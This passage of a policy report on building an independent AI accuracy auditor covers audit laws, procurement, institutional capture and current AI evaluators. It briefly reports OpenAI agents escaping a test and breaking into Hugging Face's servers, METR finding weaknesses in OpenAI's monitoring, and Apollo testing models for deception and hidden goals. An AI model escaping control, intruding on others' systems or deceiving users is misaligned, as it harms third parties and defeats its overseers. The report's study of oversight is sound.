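But the developer would still choose its IVO. The bill forbids tying an annual auditor's fee to the result, and leaves the detailed rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. It also protects a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. A victim would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness. The immunity covers only losses from catastrophes, so it would not help an accuracy auditor sued by a developer over a bad score.

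The bill doesn't cover everyday accuracy, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gave a thousand parents the wrong dose of paracetamol. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crimes or a model escaping control.

The bill's prospects were poor in the autumn. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that on 16 September Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not say when the committee might vote on a bipartisan AI bill, presumably this one, and said it might not be until 2027. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month, according to *September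 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### State laws

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits don't start until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep the unredacted version, but Illinois has no clear way to tell whether an auditor did a bad job. New York passed a similar requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern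 Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

California chose a voluntary system, in which no developer has to use an independent verification organization (IVO). Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), signed on 9 September, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed August amendments that dropped a planned state commission and state safety standards, but still thought the bill premature.

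From January 2029, a companion law will allow only registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers, and anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that one safeguard was weakened. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

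An accuracy auditor that tests public chatbots on its own initiative probably won't have to register. California's IVO law defines a covered audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and the registration law appears to be aimed at the same work. The auditor might still choose to follow the independence rules and add back the 12 months.

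Connecticut will pilot the IVO model. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five organisations, and a university policy institute must evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). BABL AI, an auditing firm, gives the start date as July 2027. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea, Fathom reports. The Connecticut evaluation may be the first real evidence on whether IVOs work, and it would be more informative if the state had two of them test the same product.

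### Procurement

Procurement is probably the quickest way to give accuracy scores force, because a buyer doesn't need a new law. A group of hospitals can announce that it will buy only summary tools with an independently measured error rate of 5% or less. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, with stricter requirements for health and defence.

A fixed 5% limit puts pressure on the auditor over very small differences. On a test with 2,200 questions, a tool with a true error rate of 4.8% would fail about 31% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5.2% would pass about 35% of the time. A vendor that failed by three questions would contest every one of them. The buyer could instead retest close cases with new questions and reject a tool without a retest only if its measured rate was above about 6%, where chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

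The buyer should set the limit itself. If an auditor recommends a limit of 5% and then measures a tool at 5.1%, the result depends on the auditor's judgement twice, in the choice of limit and in the measurement.

### Insurers

In 1893 insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year, with insurers' backing, he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they wanted to know which products started fires. Manufacturers wanted the laboratory's approval because it made their products easier to insure and sell.

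AI has no such arrangement yet, partly because it isn't clear which losses insurers will cover. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require developers that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that excludes AI errors has little reason to care about error rates, but one that covers a hospital's malpractice claims might offer the hospital a lower premium for using a more accurate tool.

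Insurers would press the auditor to test for the errors that lead to expensive claims, and to give them results early. They could pay for extra questions on medicines, but the auditor should exclude those questions from the overall error rate and publish the results to everyone on the same day.

### Guidelines and professional bodies

Cochrane has no authority over doctors, but its reviews influence them because the World Health Organization and national panels use the reviews to write treatment guidelines. The panels also weigh costs, side effects and what patients want, so Cochrane can report what a drug does without deciding whether a health service should pay for it. An accuracy auditor could work with professional bodies in the same way. A pharmacists' association, for example, could advise its members not to use any chatbot with an error rate above 1% on children's doses.

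Guideline panels work to deadlines, so a reviewer may have to choose between a rushed answer and one that arrives too late to matter. An auditor could face the same choice if a pharmacists' committee wanted a score before its spring meeting. Mistakes in a review also spread further once a guideline relies on it, because doctors who follow the guideline may never see the review. The auditor should keep a list of the organisations that use its scores and tell them when it corrects one.

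### Labels

Labels can reach people who would never read an audit. When Meta's fact-checking partners rated a post false, Meta put a warning on it and showed it to fewer people. Because Meta required these partners to have the International Fact-Checking Network's approval, that approval became worth money, and the network's assessors in effect decided who could apply for a contract.

An app store could show each chatbot's error rate next to its price. But Google and Microsoft both run app stores and make chatbots, so they would be displaying their own scores and their rivals'. They could shrink the label, delay updating it after a bad result, or remove it. A label also has little room for a margin of error, so users may think a chatbot with a 4.1% error rate is more accurate than one with 4.4% when the chatbots are equally accurate. Letter grades would hide small differences, but they would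 cause disputes over scores near each grade boundary, just as a procurement limit would for scores near the limit.

Developers will make their own labels too, by advertising good scores. Certifiers control who can use their marks and how. An auditor can similarly let companies use its name only if they also state the product version, the test date and the margin of error.

### Legal duties

The strongest incentive is protection in court, which California's IVO bill originally offered. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its system was certified when someone was hurt. The injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption, and the final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

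The final version is better for accuracy audits. With a presumption, a pass could save a developer many millions of dollars, giving it a strong reason to find a lenient auditor. A low average error rate is also weak evidence about a particular mistake. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time can still have given a dangerous answer to the person who is suing, perhaps on a subject where it is usually wrong.

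Regulators could use the auditor's scores without any presumption. For example, an independent test of the version on sale could supply the evidence that the FTC now requires from Workado. A regulator could also compare a company's advertised error rate with the auditor's and ask the company to explain any difference.

Lawyers on both sides will then want the auditor's records. They may demand the private test set, the graders' names and every internal email about a disputed answer. If a court made the questions public, the auditor could lose a test set worth $1.76 million in a single lawsuit. The auditor should ask courts to keep unreleased questions under seal, and budget for replacing any that get out.

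## How such bodies are captured, and the warning signs

An accuracy auditor can follow all its rules on funding and conflicts of interest and still serve developers or the government of the day. Companies can write the standards it applies, or it can become dependent on a vendor's cooperation. People who dislike its findings can target its budget or its customers. All of this has happened to older bodies, usually with early signs that an outsider could have seen.

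### Companies that write the rules

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. If the European Commission accepts the standards, developers that follow them get the same legal presumption of compliance as toy makers. If a standard let vendors pick their own measure, a vendor whose system never declines to answer could advertise its accuracy and leave out its error rate.

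In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

The count is crude, because it groups a small start-up with Microsoft, and some consultants may have no client with a stake. National standards bodies, not individual members, vote on the final text. But the drafting works by consensus, so people who can attend every meeting shape a standard long before the vote, and large companies can pay staff to attend.

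Standards bodies also have good reason to include companies. Engineers who run AI systems know which measurements are practical and which requirements developers would meet only on paper. Academics get little credit for standards work, and most charities can't spare anyone for years of meetings. JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025 even with all its company members. Without them, it would probably have taken even longer or produced standards nobody could use.

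With a list of members, an outsider could have counted the members' employers when the committee started work in 2021. CEN and CENELEC don't routinely publish such a list, which was itself a warning sign.

The obvious safeguard is to limit company seats to a third, the same limit as for panel members with conflicts of interest. To reach that share while keeping all 79 company members, JTC 21 would need 94 more members from outside industry. Paying them $100 an hour for one day a week, 46 weeks a year, would cost about $3.5 million a year. The committee could instead drop 47 of the 79, which would avoid that cost but lose much of its practical knowledge. An accuracy auditor can use a smaller group to write its marking rules. If three of nine members came from industry, paying the other six on the same terms would cost about $221,000 a year.

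### Certifiers that depend on their customers

TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection companies that grew out of the boiler associations, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP chose the certifier and paid its fees. The company filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by March 2010, when French inspectors discovered the fraud. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

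TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never went through the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. It also never ordered tests of the implants themselves.

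TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it too. The court cases have been mainly about whether it was negligent, not whether it went easy on a paying customer, so they don't prove that the fees affected its judgement. But TÜV Rheinland had little commercial reason to look harder, because a surprise visit would have annoyed PIP, which could have taken its business to another certifier.

Lawsuits are a slow way to keep certifiers careful, and the courts disagreed about how much a certifier has to do. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim. In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed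 that in 2015, and the country's top civil court sent the case back in 2018. A Paris appeal court found negligence in 2021, 11 years after the implants had left the market.

The US Food and Drug Administration gave an early public sign of trouble in 2000, when it inspected PIP's factory and sent the company a warning letter listing at least 11 problems with how it made its saline implants. The silicone implants were a different product, but a surgeon or journalist could have asked why American inspectors had found so many problems at a factory that kept its European certificate. They could also have asked TÜV Rheinland how many of its visits had been unannounced.

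The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. This requirement was part of a wider tightening of the rules, which left fewer certifiers qualified. Manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028.

An accuracy auditor would face the danger of vendors preparing for its tests mainly with hospital tools, because a vendor that knows the test date could set up a special version or have staff check the tool's summaries first. The auditor should test the copy that the hospital uses every day, on a date the vendor doesn't know. Checking 200 summaries at 92 minutes each would cost about $31,000, and the hospital would also have to spend time protecting patients' privacy.

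### Back surgeons against a federal agency

In December 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, a US federal body that studied which treatments work, published guidelines on acute low back pain. The agency said that most patients recover within about a month and that surgery helps only a few. Researchers it funded had also found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae.

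Many back surgeons were furious. The North American Spine Society attacked the research, and a surgeon on its board founded a lobby group, the Center for Patient Advocacy, which urged Congress to abolish the agency. Sofamor Danek, which made screws for spinal surgery, sued to block the guidelines, arguing that the agency's panel had broken the law on federal advisory committees. The company lost the case.

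The agency survived, but Congress cut its budget by about a fifth, from roughly $160 million to $125 million. The agency stopped writing treatment guidelines in 1996, after producing 19. In 1999 Congress removed the word "Policy" from its name.

The surgeons were one cause among several. Republicans had just won control of Congress and wanted to cut spending, and many of them associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health reform. The agency also had few defenders against the few thousand surgeons who stood to lose a lot. Millions of patients would have benefited from better advice on back pain, but each stood to gain only a little, and hardly any of them had heard of the agency.

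The clearest warning was that the critics went from disputing the evidence on fusion, which is a normal scientific argument, to demanding that Congress close the agency. An outsider could also have noticed that a surgeon ran the group speaking for patients. Both signs were visible before Congress settled the budget.

The agency responded by splitting the job. From 1997 it paid research centres to review the evidence and left the recommendations to professional societies and others. That gave opponents less to attack and gave the agency allies who needed its reviews. But it also reduced the agency's influence, because a society of surgeons can read an unwelcome review and still recommend the operation. An accuracy auditor that lets hospitals and pharmacists' associations set the error limits likewise gains protection and allies but loses influence.

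### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard tests chatbots and rates the reliability of news sites from 0 to 100. Advertisers use the ratings to keep their ads off sites they don't want to fund. The ratings have angered publishers on the left and the right. Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued for defamation and lost. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low rating, lobbied Republican politicians to act, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

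The FTC, which also acted against Workado, says it has been investigating collusion in advertising, but NewsGuard says the agency has been punishing it for its ratings. The order of events is important for judging these claims, and the court papers and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* make it fairly clear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, accuses NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" and calls for an investigation |
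| January 2025 | President Trump makes Ferguson the FTC's chairman |
| 20 May 2025 | The FTC demands NewsGuard's records since January 2018, including its methods and customers |
| 23 June 2025 | The FTC allows two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG, to merge if they don't steer advertising by publishers' political or ideological views |
| Late July 2025 | Newsmax and others comment that the condition may not be strong enough |
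| 26 September 2025 | The final order extends the condition to views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" |
| 16 January 2026 | NewsGuard asks the FTC to cancel its demand for records |
| 6 February 2026 | NewsGuard sues the FTC |
| March 2026 | The FTC refuses to cancel the demand |
| 15 April 2026 | The FTC and eight states sue three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which settle immediately on similar terms |
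| 16 April 2026 | The FTC drops its demand, saying the settlements have made it unnecessary |
| Soon afterwards | Judge Dabney Friedrich denies NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, and NewsGuard appeals |
| 6 October 2026 | A federal appeals court hears the case |

The collusion argument in the FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) deserves to be taken seriously. It concerns six companies that together handled $81 billion of the $155 billion spent through US media buyers in 2023. In 2018 they set up a joint body through their trade association and agreed on a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content unfit for any advertising. A vice-president of the association said agencies "have to put competition aside" on the subject. In 2022 an industry alliance they belonged to added misinformation to the list. That spring, IPG told its rivals that it was avoiding sites that failed NewsGuard's ratings, and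 Publicis told them that it would suggest NewsGuard to clients.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they can prevent a customer or supplier turned away by one company from going to another. If agencies that buy half of all advertising adopt a common blacklist based on NewsGuard's ratings, a publisher on it has few other buyers for its ad space, even if the ratings are fair. Advertisers also lose, since agencies no longer compete to offer them better tools.

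But the evidence about NewsGuard itself is thin. The FTC didn't sue it, and a company can tell a rival which rating service it uses without the two agreeing to use it. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools. The three companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported, so no court has tested the FTC's account.

The orders also seem to go further than a ban on collusion, since they would restrict even an agency that had never discussed the matter with its rivals. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the settlements bar an agency from considering a publisher's political or ideological views unless a client tells it to, and limit its use of journalistic standards set by a third party. The orders against Dentsu, WPP and Publicis last ten years, according to Columbia Gorge News. The FTC announced that Havas,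 the last of the six, later accepted a similar order. NewsGuard can still sell to advertisers directly, but most large advertisers buy through these agencies.

Both sides rely on the chronology. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, points out that the Omnicom order came after the demand for records, so it could not have caused it. The FTC had also sent demands to 16 other organisations, and NewsGuard had not named a particular article or rating that provoked its demand. Those are fair points, but Ferguson had publicly accused NewsGuard six months before the demand, and the wording that did most to cut off its customers appeared after a company with a low rating had asked for something stronger. This doesn't prove retaliation, because an official who sincerely believed in the conspiracy might have done the same things in the same order.

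The procedure was poor either way. Ferguson wrote the decision rejecting the claim that he had retaliated, and he cast the only vote because the one other commissioner had stepped aside. Peter Gøtzsche's appeal at Cochrane had the same weakness, because it went back to the board that had expelled him.

NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages of documents. It estimated its legal costs in January 2026 at more than 28% of its revenue from brand-safety services. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* quotes its lawyer as saying over 30% of *total* revenue, a much bigger claim than the one in NewsGuard's complaint. The lawyer also told the judge that NewsGuard had stopped publishing some reports on misinformation within the United States and now covered only foreign misinformation. But Ferguson's decision says the demand "apparently had no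 impact on NewsGuard's speech".

In the latest ruling, Friedrich refused to grant NewsGuard an injunction. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm, which is harm that a later victory could not put right. Friedrich left NewsGuard free to ask again. The appeals court judges also pressed NewsGuard on what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They appear not to have ruled yet. Neither court has decided whether the FTC broke the law.

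Media Matters, a left-wing group that monitors the press, had more success against a similar demand. A different judge blocked it in August 2025, and that October the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court now considering NewsGuard's case, refused to lift the injunction. The FTC later withdrew the demand and agreed never to send a similar one, according to Media Matters (2026). Media Matters could point to one article, about advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X, that had set off a series of investigations. A body that publishes thousands of ratings, or error rates at regular intervals, may find it harder to show which of them angered an official.

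Outsiders had plenty of warning. Ferguson's accusations and the comments on the merger were public. Anyone could have compared the June and September versions of the order and seen the new words about accuracy in news. NewsGuard's reports later became narrower, which was perhaps the most worrying sign for its readers.

An accuracy auditor can partly protect itself by giving its scores away, so that nobody can silence it by ordering a few large customers to stop buying. NewsGuard's business was exposed to that kind of pressure because six companies controlled half the ad-buying market. An auditor that gives its scores away loses the income it could have earned by selling them.

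The audit body should also let each buyer decide separately how to use the scores. A joint announcement by competing hospitals that they will refuse any tool with an error rate above 5% could resemble the Brand Safety Floor, so they should take legal advice before making one. Hospitals that set their own limits run less legal risk, but each has much less power over a vendor than a group would.

Finally, the auditor's legal budget has to allow for a dispute on this scale. A legal bill equal to 28% of a $6 million budget would be $1.68 million. The board couldn't pay it from the two-year reserve proposed earlier, which it may use only to replace lost income. A separate legal fund of that size would use money that could pay for nearly four years of writing new questions for the basic test, at $440,000 a year.

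### Announcing a body before defining it

On 27 April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The department paused the board three weeks later and abolished it in August, after its outside advisers concluded that the board wasn't needed.

The Department of Homeland Security said its Disinformation Governance Board was an internal working group with no power to act on its own. The board was meant to coordinate existing work, such as countering smugglers' false promises to migrants, and ensure that it respected free speech. But the department announced the board without publishing its charter, so people had to guess its powers from its name and the department it belonged to. "Governance" of disinformation sounded like control over speech, and the department also runs immigration enforcement and the Secret Service. Republicans compared the board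 to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Some civil liberties groups also objected, because a later administration could have used a vaguely defined board against its own critics. Nina Jankowicz, the board's director, received threats and resigned.

The board was stopped without being captured. An outsider could have spotted the problem on the first day by checking for a document that set out the board's powers and their limits.

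The founder of an accuracy auditor should publish the charter before announcing a director. The charter should state that the auditor tests AI products, never judges what people say, can't order anyone to remove or correct anything, and takes no instructions from ministers about test questions or answers. A dull name with "AI testing" in it would be safer than one with "truth" or "disinformation". Publishing early gives opponents a few extra months to organise. A narrow charter also rules out some useful work, such as checking a politician's claims during an election, even when the check is badly needed.

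### What an outsider can count

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so patterns are more useful evidence than single cases. People with AI skills are likely to work for AI developers at some point, and an auditor that never changed a finding after a developer complained would be ignoring its own mistakes.

In the earlier example, developers contested 40 reference answers and independent experts found 11 of them wrong. Suppose one developer had brought 12 of the 40 challenges and won eight, while the others won three of their 28. If every challenge had the same chance of success, a split that favourable to one company would occur less than one time in 1,000. The company may have contested only the clearest mistakes, which an outsider could check by reading the eight rulings if the auditor publishes its reasons.

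Staff moves need similar care. A grader who passed a company's disputed answers in May and started work there in September is more of a worry than a librarian who wrote history questions and then joined a developer. For reports, the protocol gives the planned publication date, so anyone can measure delays and check whether the late reports had bad news for a funder.

The thresholds below are suggestions. Reaching one is a reason to ask the auditor for an explanation. If the auditor refuses to supply the figures, that is more worrying than most figures it could report.

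| What to count | Where to look | When to ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share of income | Annual accounts | Above 20%, especially for more than two years |
| Money or free services from individual developers | Funding statements | Any amount outside the common pool |
| Committee seats by employer | Membership lists and minutes | More than a third from companies with a stake, or no list |
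| Staff moves to developers | Staff pages and professional profiles | Anyone joins a company within a year of marking its product |
| Days between planned and actual publication | Protocol and report | Any delay without a published reason, or repeated delays to bad results |
| Findings changed after developer review | Log of challenges and rulings | One developer wins far more often than the rest, or the log gives no reasons |
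| Tests the vendor knew about beforehand | Methods section | All tests of a product |
| Subjects dropped since the last round | The two protocols | A subject disappears soon after a complaint from a company or official |
| Calls to cut the budget or close the auditor | Speeches, lobbying records and comments on proposed rules | Critics stop disputing the findings and attack the auditor's existence |
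| Legal costs as a share of spending | Annual accounts | Above 10%, or a sudden rise after a critical report |
| Changes to the charter | Published versions, compared line by line | New limits on what the auditor can test, or new powers for a minister |

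## How today's AI evaluation institutes compare

Nine organisations do much of the best-known independent testing of AI models. Only one of them, Artificial Analysis, regularly publishes how often models get facts wrong, and it is a private company that sells services to developers. Most of the others look for catastrophic risks or rank models by ability. Many need a developer's permission to do their most important work, which gives the developer some say over what they publish.

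### The British and American government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute began in 2023 with £100 million. CAISI is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Both test unreleased models under agreements with developers, and both publish research, guidance and selected results.

Politicians changed the direction of both the British and American institutes in 2025. In February a British minister replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name and told it to concentrate on national security and foreign AI. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a politician with the same power over an accuracy auditor could tell it to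 stop testing a subject.

Each institute has occasionally measured accuracy. In December 2025, a team led by researchers at the British institute published a study in *Science* on political persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 language models, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But this was a one-off study, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade people, which most users don't do.

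In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. All the models faced the same questions, but a test about Chinese propaganda can't measure how often a model repeats American propaganda. An accuracy auditor that got its questions from one government would have the same problem.

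### METR's donors and free tokens

METR, an American nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It gets most of its money from foundations, pooled funds and individuals. It also receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small income from advising the EU's AI Office. It has never taken money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models.

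Despite these limits, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That would cover the $6 million annual budget suggested for an accuracy auditor for almost 12 years. Donors can evidently afford independent AI testing, although they have mostly paid for work on catastrophic risks.

METR accepts large amounts of free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR needs many of them because its agents can work on one task for hours. If developers stopped providing them, METR would have to buy them or run fewer tests.

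An accuracy auditor can easily afford the tokens it uses. Suppose each answer uses 2,000 tokens and a developer charges $50 per million. A test of 2,200 questions would then cost $220 per system, or $2,200 for ten. Even if web searches and long reasoning made that ten times as expensive, the total would be $22,000, less than 0.4% of the budget. Accepting free tokens from developers would save little and give critics an obvious complaint.

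METR's ban on company money also doesn't cover investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, many of which Tallinn pays for. Both men have long been interested in AI research, so the donations don't show that METR favours Anthropic. But an accuracy auditor needs to ask large donors whether they own shares in a developer, or it will miss this kind of conflict.

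METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of using AI to automate its research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and said it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

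Dependence on access can still affect an evaluator in less visible ways. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the process, including its decisions to let participants withdraw silently and to challenge relatively few redactions.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's next big assessment examined one company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse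 data.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any findings depended heavily on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

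Readers can therefore see that evidence was redacted, but they can't judge it for themselves. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published evidence also allows a wide range of estimates. METR's main estimate from Anthropic's test scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. An outsider who prefers 1.4 to 2 can't check whether the redacted evidence would show which is right.

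A British parliamentary committee couldn't get the evidence either. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic would not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, which it called highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

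There is a reasonable case for the redactions. Competitors could learn from the details of Anthropic's research, and a group worried about the speed of AI progress would not want to help them. Without the right to redact, Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less. METR's conclusion, based on evidence nobody else outside the company has seen, is more useful than no outside assessment.

An accuracy auditor should accept far less secrecy, because error rates don't tell a rival how to build a model. Suppose the auditor checks a summary tool on equal numbers of records at three hospitals and finds errors in 4%, 6% and 11% of the summaries. If the vendor could remove the worst result as commercially sensitive, the published average would fall from 7% to 5%. The vendor should be able to ask the auditor to remove patients' details and security weaknesses, but never a result, the number of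 summaries tested or the marking rules.

### Working inside the company

Developers are now giving some evaluators longer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

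This kind of access lets evaluators find things that a company wouldn't think to send them. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do, and a company that supplies their equipment may be able to see what they are looking at. An accuracy auditor that tests through ordinary customer accounts mostly avoids both risks.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is good but hard to apply. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it can't evaluate the company without its cooperation. Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when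 customers trust Anthropic's products. The conflict rules proposed earlier for an accuracy auditor's panel would bar an Accenture consultant who works on those products.

Access is also not enough to make a test good. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. An outside team can repeat an accuracy test on a public chatbot fairly cheaply, but hardly anyone could repeat eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

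### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on its employees to answer their questions, which can cause problems, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what they had done.

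The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

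Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company can have good reasons to punish someone for sharing secrets, even with an evaluator it invited, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. In either case, other employees may be more careful about what they tell METR. Despite the dispute, METR published the results of a three-week test on 22 October that had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

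An evaluator that interviews a company's employees should first agree with the company in writing on who may speak and what they may share. The company should promise not to punish anyone who keeps to that agreement, and an outsider should decide whether someone broke it. An accuracy auditor would need these terms only for work such as examining how a hospital vendor counts its errors. For an ordinary test of a chatbot, the auditor has no reason to speak to the developer's staff until it gives them the retired questions.

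### Apollo Research's case for charging developers

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether AI models deceive their users or secretly pursue goals of their own. Unlike METR, it generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this practice by pointing to larger, well-established industries in which evaluators get paid, but leaves open whether other arrangements might be better once AI evaluation has matured.

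Apollo has rules to protect its independence. It refuses any fee that depends on the result. Outside its contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation can't work on its evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

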